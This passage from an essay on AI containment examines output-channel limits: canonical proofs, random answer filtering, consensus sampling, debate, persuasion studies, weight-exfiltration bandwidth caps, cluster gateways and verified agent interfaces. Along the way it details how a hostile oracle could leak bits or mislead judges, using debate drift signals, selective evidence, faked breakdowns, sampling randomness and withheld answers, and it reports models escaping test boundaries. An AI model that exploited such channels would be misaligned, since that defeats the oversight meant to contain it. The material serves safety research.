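A program can remove most of this choice by putting the proof into a standard form. It deletes every line that the conclusion doesn't depend on, sorts the rest by a fixed rule and renames the variables in order. The oracle can still choose between proofs that rest on different ideas. To remove that choice too, the operators could demand the shortest proof, and the alphabetically first one if several are equally short. Only one proof fits that description, but an ordinary proof checker can't confirm that no shorter one exists.

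An *interactive proof* can confirm claims of this kind. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier, which picks some of its questions at random. Suppose somebody tells a colour-blind person holding two balls that the balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the other person could only guess, and would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

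Computer scientists have proved that a verifier using secret random choices can, by questioning a prover, check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. The verifier can use this method to build a unique answer one bit at a time. It asks whether any acceptable answer starts with 0, makes the prover prove the "yes" or "no", and moves on to the next bit. The verifier then discards the conversation, and the operators see only the finished answer. The prover can talk at length inside the box, but it can affect what leaves the box only by choosing whether to cooperate.

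This requires a question that somebody can state mathematically. Convincing the verifier may also take the prover far more computing than finding the answer.

### Picking at random among acceptable answers

Most practical tasks have a great many acceptable answers. Billions of bridge designs might meet a set of requirements, and a hostile oracle could pick the one that suits its own aims. In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) proposes randomly ruling out most of the acceptable answers before the oracle chooses.

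The operators draw a random rule that gives every possible answer a label from 0 to m − 1, and they accept only answers with the label 0. Such rules are short to write down and quick to apply, so a simple program can check the label. Let S be the number of acceptable answers and D the number of those that are dangerous. Each answer gets the label 0 with probability 1/m, so by the union bound

P(at least one dangerous answer survives) ≤ D/m.

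On average, S/m acceptable answers survive, and Fischer proves that the chance of none surviving is below m/S.

Suppose there are 2^60 acceptable answers, of which 2^20 (about a million) are dangerous, and the operators set m to 2^40. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is then at most one in a million, as is the chance that no acceptable answer survives. About a million acceptable answers remain, so the oracle keeps 20 bits of free choice, but almost certainly none of those answers is dangerous. Like a quantilizer, this method limits how selectively the system can search, but the operators impose the limit from outside, so they don't have to trust the system to draw its answers at random.

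An oracle could undermine the method by pretending to find nothing. The operators might then lower m to make the task easier, and lowering it to 2^15 would let about 32 dangerous answers survive on average. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles and replacing any that withhold answers, which works unless they all withhold the same ones. One commenter on his post points out that an oracle's choice to answer or stay silent also sends one bit per question, and wonders whether a kilobyte sent this way could be enough to conquer the world. Sending a kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions.

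The more basic assumption is that dangerous answers are rare. Fischer argues that an answer is dangerous only if something has optimized it heavily for another goal, and that few answers are like this. Another commenter, Gwern, replies that computer systems are normally insecure. He imagines an oracle whose honest plan for cancer research leaves the default password on a database, which lets the oracle leak onto the internet. If half of all acceptable plans have a flaw like that, about half of the plans that survive the random rule will have one too.

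Gwern adds that an oracle with one bit of influence could use it to choose the less secure of two popular databases. One reader replies that Fischer's method wouldn't let the oracle choose the database directly, and Fischer agrees. If the random rule left two answers, the oracle would choose between two complete plans. Suppose half of all plans use the weaker database. The chance that at least one of two random plans uses it is then 75%, so a hostile choice raises the risk from 50% to 75%. The choice adds fairly little here, but Gwern is right that the risk was already high.

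Fischer leaves open how to choose m in practice. Operators can try to estimate S from similar problems that people have already solved, but they have no comparable way to estimate D.

### Output that several models agree on

A program or picture can also carry a message that no practical inspection would find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares models with each other instead of inspecting their output. The method relies on a generative model's ability to calculate how likely it was to produce any given output, which a person can't do.

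Suppose there are three models, and the operators believe that two are safe but don't know which. A program picks a model at random, takes an output from it, and asks all three how likely they were to produce that output. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the two smallest probabilities) / (average of all three).

The program will probably accept a text if the three models give it similar probabilities. If a hostile model is certain to write a text that each of the others would write one time in a billion, the program accepts it about three times in a billion. After a rejection, the program tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer.

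With s models assumed to be safe, the guarantee is that

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The result holds for any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write that definition down. Kalai and colleagues also show that the untrusted models have no more influence than if they had picked one of R drafts written by the safe models or chosen to output nothing. Choosing among these R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, however long the output is. With R = 31, the untrusted models determine at most 5 bits of a page that could hold 14,000 bits.

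The program often gives no answer when the safe models differ. The overlap between two models is the sum, over every possible output, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If the safe models overlap by 20%, the program gives no answer at most 48% of the time when R is 7 and at most 4% when R is 31. For long texts, the overlap between honest models can be close to zero because the same content can be phrased in so many ways. The method therefore suits yes-or-no answers, chemical formulas and other tightly specified outputs much better than free explanations.

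Kalai and colleagues tried it on 30 requests for pictures. One of the three sources hid a 20-digit number in every picture it made. Choosing a source at random would have returned a picture with the number a third of the time. The program never returned one, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. Thirty requests are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 12%, and the hostile source was deliberately simple.

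In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai said that the guarantee is weak for harms that even the good models often cause. If each good model has a 5% risk and R is 10, the bound is 50%. The guarantee also applies to only one request at a time, so the leaked bits add up over many requests. If all the models share a flaw, as they might after similar training, their agreement is no evidence of safety.

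### What explanations do to people's judgment

None of these methods helps an engineer who has only one oracle and an answer no program can check. The engineer could ask the oracle for its reasons, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that research on whether this helps has produced conflicting results. Explanations helped people use AI advice efficiently in some experiments but made them more likely to accept wrong advice in others.

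In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct AI advice in 69.9% of trials without an explanation and 74.6% with one. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people more compliant but showed no sign of helping them tell good advice from bad.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

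| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI alone was right 60% of the time. Together with the table, this implies people got about 73% of the questions right with the language model's explanations and 49% with bare answers. One likely reason the explanations helped is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

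An explanation can also seem useful for the wrong reason, such as the system's apparent confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants found written explanations particularly helpful when the system was correct or highly confident. A hostile system could exploit this by always sounding confident.

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, also being trained to spot errors, would accept. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the large model's correct solutions. But the researchers also trained the large model to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept, and people became worse at judging those. Clear writing therefore helps a reader check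 an answer only if it isn't meant to hide mistakes.

### Debate between AI systems

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second system that is rewarded for exposing the first one's mistakes. The two argue for opposite answers until they reach a point small enough for a human judge to check. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In theory, a weak judge watching two ideal debaters can settle the same very large class of problems as interactive proofs.

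*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with a debate. The adviser caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring relevant evidence. However, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive results come from judges who couldn't see the source material, so part of debate's benefit may have come from debaters quoting facts that the judges could have looked up if they'd had access. It also warns that a lying debater can win by being more convincing.

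The kind of judge matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what the judges believed beforehand, so that it wouldn't credit debate with answers they already knew. Only the human judges corrected themselves. That is encouraging for human oversight, but it suggests that replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model may not work.

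Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater splits a false argument into so many steps that the honest one can't find the flaw, even when it knows the conclusion is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that this problem cast doubt on debate's early promise, and that later rules made progress on it. Those rules protect an honest debater only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

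A debate that reaches the right verdict may still be unsafe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can choose among many correct arguments for a correct verdict. A debater that wants the judge to blame the maintenance crew might prove that a bridge is unsafe using only evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance.

The simplest example is a program that has to find any one of several marked entries in a long list. Suppose three-quarters of the marked entries are in the first half of the list if some hidden fact is true, and one-quarter if it is false. If the fact is equally likely to be true or false, even an honest program that picks a marked entry at random reveals 0.19 bits about it. A program that deliberately chose which half to answer from based on the fact could reveal nearly a whole bit, and all its answers would still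 be correct.

A debater can also signal a hidden fact to the judge in one of the standard debate designs. In this design, one debater reports a probability for each step of a long calculation, and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. Honest estimates vary a little, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. The first debater can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up or down, depending on the fact. Holland and colleagues prove that the information the judge receives grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the judge could work out the whole fact. A debater that halves the shift therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

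They propose letting the opponent challenge a steady drift over many rounds as well as a single bad report. Checking 100 rounds together can catch shifts about a tenth as large. This requires more work from the judge and stops only this way of sending a message, so a debater could still send one by choosing which evidence about the bridge to present.

### Longer messages persuade more

The risk of asking for explanations depends on how much more persuasive a system becomes when it can say more. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

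Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 points (41%) more than its message did, which implies that the message alone shifted them by about 7 points. Conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted opinions 52% more than its message did.

The content of the models' arguments affected persuasion more than personalization did. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims were less accurate when models made more of them. In conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with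 78% otherwise. Deliberate lies didn't seem to cause the added persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

That study compared different strategies but did not cap the length of a model's replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) capped reply length in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which was first released in June 2026 and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

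The researchers then coached the debaters and restricted some of the AI systems to human length and speed. The coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points compared with a neutral chat. The unrestricted AI systems shifted them by 4.1 points more than the debaters did, and the restricted ones did no better than the debaters. The restricted systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted systems.

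This is the most direct evidence that limiting an AI system's output makes it less persuasive, though the effect can be weak. The restriction removed more than four-fifths of the AI systems' words but only about 30% of their effect on opinions. The slower replies may have caused some of that reduction, because the experiment changed length and speed together.

Participants could not reliably detect false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. An explanation full of facts may therefore seem easy to check even though few readers check it.

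The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this offers little protection if someone acts on an oracle's advice as soon as they read it. The AI could also influence what people did with real money. In another test, it increased donations to a children's charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

Neither study tested a bare recommendation, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect would remain if the answer were only one bit. In the trolley experiment, a one-sentence recommendation influenced people at least as much as one with an argument. Length seems to increase influence more on political questions, where people already have opinions and an adviser has to give them reasons to change their minds.

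### Questions with and without a way out

People can avoid the conflict when they know exactly what a right answer must do and can test it before relying on it. They can do this for the factors of a number, timetables, formal proofs and programs with a precise specification. The operators then need no explanation, and they can remove much of the oracle's choice over which answer to give by requiring a standard form or using random selection.

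People can check some answers only by experiment, not by computer. An oracle can name one of 1,024 drugs in ten bits, and without any explanation from the oracle, doctors can run a trial to find out whether the drug works. But the trial takes years and detects only the effects doctors measure. A hostile oracle could name a drug that cures the disease but causes some other harm a decade later.

People can't test an answer before acting on it when the question is whether to go to war, which line of research to fund for the next 20 years, or whether to release the oracle. They must either trust the bare answer or read an argument from a system that may be much better at persuading than they are at finding errors. Debate may improve their chances of judging correctly, but it exposes them to arguments from two such systems.

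A short answer can sometimes direct people to evidence that the oracle didn't write. If the oracle answers "girder 17", the engineer can inspect that girder, and a crack there can show that the bridge is unsafe without any argument from the oracle. This works much better for warnings than for reassurance, because no single sound girder can prove that the bridge is safe.

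## Do deployed AI systems have a limited output channel?

Every limit discussed so far depends on the AI system having no output channel other than the declared one, and on that channel being narrow. Most of the AI systems people used in 2026 met neither condition.

### Billions of tokens a minute

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. On 28 October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the interfaces that let other software use them (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%*, 2026). A year earlier, the figure was 7 billion (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

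A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, which limits how much information a token can carry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. At 17 bits per token, 32 billion tokens a minute is about 9 billion bits per second, equal to the output of 900 million people at 10 bits per second each.

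The true output is much lower, because the count includes text that the models read as well as text they write, and ordinary sentences are too predictable to carry 17 bits per token. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* warned that an earlier total mostly reflected computing effort, not real usage. But even a hundredth of the ceiling would be 90 million bits per second, or more than 6,000 pages of text each second, and that would leave out Google's own products. According to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, the company's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2026, which is more than 70 billion a minute.

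These totals are not the n in the 2^n bound, because the answers go to many different people and most are never combined. But even a single answer is too long for the bound to be useful. If each fixed message has a one in a billion chance of doing harm, the bound stops ruling anything out at 30 bits, and two tokens can carry 34 bits.

### What tools and the internet add

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. Rijo reports that people already use Google's Gemini app for such tasks and that Google plans to let its search engine make bookings and purchases.

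When an AI system has tools, its output can take effect before anyone reads it. The output can also move far more data than it contains. A 100-character command carries fewer than 500 bits, but it can copy a terabyte from one server to another. Because the system gets the result of each step, it doesn't need a plan that works the first time. Internet access adds receivers that the operators never chose, including people who don't know they are dealing with an AI system. Since the operators don't know who or what will respond to a fixed message, they can't estimate b, the chance that it does harm.

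Operators have also been wrong about which channels were open. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) describes a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models taking cybersecurity tests affected systems outside the tests, and reports that Anthropic paused external testing while it reconsidered how to contain its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models with aims their makers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

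People can also be an overlooked output channel. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers. Anthropic itself sent its models' answers to such contractors, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it later wrote that its February 2026 risk report had not considered the platforms it used for this. It then raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from very low to low.

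### Slowing the theft of a model

Anthropic does limit bandwidth, but to prevent theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, describes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The weights are a very large file, so sending them out creates unusual traffic that security systems can notice and block.

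Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. One early benefit was that the company had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic has since built prototypes of isolated environments and plans to run models in such environments soon.

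Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the line out carries one megabit per second.

| What leaves | Bits | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 8 trillion | 93 days |
| A page of text | 14,265 | a seventieth of a second |
| A protein sequence of 300 residues | 1,297 | about a thousandth of a second |

The security staff would have three months to notice the theft, but in that time the line could carry about 560 million pages. The limit therefore protects the weights but does almost nothing to shield the world from what the model writes.

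An output cap is also hard to apply to a popular model. At a hundredth of the ceiling worked out above, Google's interfaces would send out about a terabyte of text a day in ordinary use. The total traffic is much larger than the text itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token sent to a customer can come with about 200 bytes of packaging, roughly a hundred times the size of its content. A single cap that allowed all of a large provider's traffic would be too loose to protect the weights. The provider would need separate limits for smaller groups of machines, or a way to tell customers' answers from stolen data.

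### Side channels and a gateway for a whole cluster

A *side channel* carries information through some feature of a system that its designers didn't intend as a signal, such as the timing of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would close most side channels on the lines out of a computing cluster. They designed it for international agreements on AI that might require a data centre's operator to show an auditor that it ran only the work it had declared. The gateway is therefore meant to guard against a dishonest operator, but a hostile AI system that controlled its own output could use some of the same side channels.

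The gateway would sit on every line between the cluster and the outside. It would compute a *hash* of all data that passes through, a short fingerprint that the operator could not in practice match with different data later. The auditor would receive only the hashes. The operator would store the data and have to send any part the auditor picks to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation and check that the results match.

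The gateway also makes it harder to hide messages in the traffic. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with fields that can hold almost any number, including an encoded message. The gateway overwrites those fields with random numbers. To generate these numbers, the operator and the auditor each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The gateway then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

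Two of the remaining routes differ greatly in size, and the larger is the text itself. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so an operator could hide a message in the picks. Rerunning the model with the same random numbers exposes nearly all such tampering, but small rounding differences between runs leave room to hide about 0.1 bits per token, compared with a maximum of 17. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could therefore leak 40 million bits per second, or a terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the attacker controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable could bring the leak rate close to zero, and some developers have already made much of theirs repeatable.

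The smaller route is a faked breakdown, in which an operator cuts an answer short and blames the hardware. If answers run up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can convey 13 bits. The operator could hide the fakes among the roughly 96 real breakdowns a cluster of this size would have each day, which gives about 1,250 bits a day. Leaking a terabyte this way would take some 18 million years, but leaking a 50-bit password would take about an hour, and the protein sequence in the table would take little more than a day. Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every bit. They worry that somebody could run a hidden computation inside the cluster and use such a slow channel to send out only its short result.

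If the gateway worked, the auditor could be fairly confident that what left the cluster came from declared work. The proposal leaves it to whoever writes the rules to decide which outputs are dangerous. A harmful sequence written by a declared model would still have a valid hash, and rerunning a dishonest model would reproduce its dishonest answer. The design doesn't limit what goes into the cluster, and it assumes that the gateway is the only way out, although radio signals, power lines and heat can also carry data. As of April 2026, the design existed as a specification and a software simulation, and Cankaya and colleagues were calling for someone to build a demonstration.

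### Interfaces that admit only listed actions

Another approach limits what an agent can do instead of how much it can send. An agent acts through a *framework*, ordinary software that turns the model's output into effects such as opening a file. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework without assuming anything about the model. The example is PocketFlow, a small framework with four types of action. Its policy lets an agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps.

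The proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted types. A program called Dafny checks that the framework produces only effects the policy allows, whichever action the AI returns. The proof covers every choice the AI could make, so it still holds for a more capable AI. As with a chess engine restricted to legal moves, the number of bits the AI emits no longer matters for any harm the policy actually excludes.

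The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the interface. It doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware, or side channels such as timing. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the framework inside a conventional sandbox, but they note that a serious flaw in Linux, on which many sandboxes rely, went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also warn that if the interface includes an action that can run any command, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on those commands.

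Someone also has to write the policy correctly. Moon and Varshney had language models draft the formal conditions and put each draft through three automatic quality checks. In one configuration, the models left a field empty because it didn't fit the software. The condition about that field was then true whatever the agent did, but the draft passed all three checks.

The proof also doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, which depend on what the words mean to a reader. An agent that is allowed to send messages to the user can send a page of persuasive falsehoods. Typed actions therefore help most against an agent that would delete files or move money itself, and least against an oracle, which is only allowed to answer questions.

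### Systems with short outputs

AI systems that sort, score or predict come closest to having a narrow output channel in ordinary use. Their outputs are usually short because the task requires no more, rather than as a way to contain the system.

| System | What it emits | Bits | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a chatbot's answers | allow or block | 1 | software, immediately |
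| Bail formula | for or against release without cash bail | 1 | a judge |
| Mammogram reader | one of five ratings | 2.3 | a radiologist |
| Protein structure predictor | a position for each atom | about 96,000 | researchers |

The last figure assumes a protein of 300 residues with 2,400 atoms, and 10,000 possible values for each of an atom's three coordinates.

Filters of the first kind output a single bit, which takes effect with nobody watching. Anthropic uses classifiers that monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A mistaken "block" denies a legitimate user an answer. A mistaken "allow" can let through a page of 14,000 bits, much as a 50-bit password can open a channel for a million-bit message. A filter with hostile aims could do serious harm with its single bit, because that bit controls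 whether the much longer output of another system gets through.

Structure predictors do a narrow task, but their output is longer than six pages of text. That output can vary little, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a laboratory can measure the shape to check the prediction. The output also has to go through several more steps before it affects a patient. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that designs drugs with AI, had raised over $2 billion, partly to advance its drug candidates. Chemists have to make each candidate and test it in the laboratory, and doctors have to test it on volunteers, before anyone can prescribe it.
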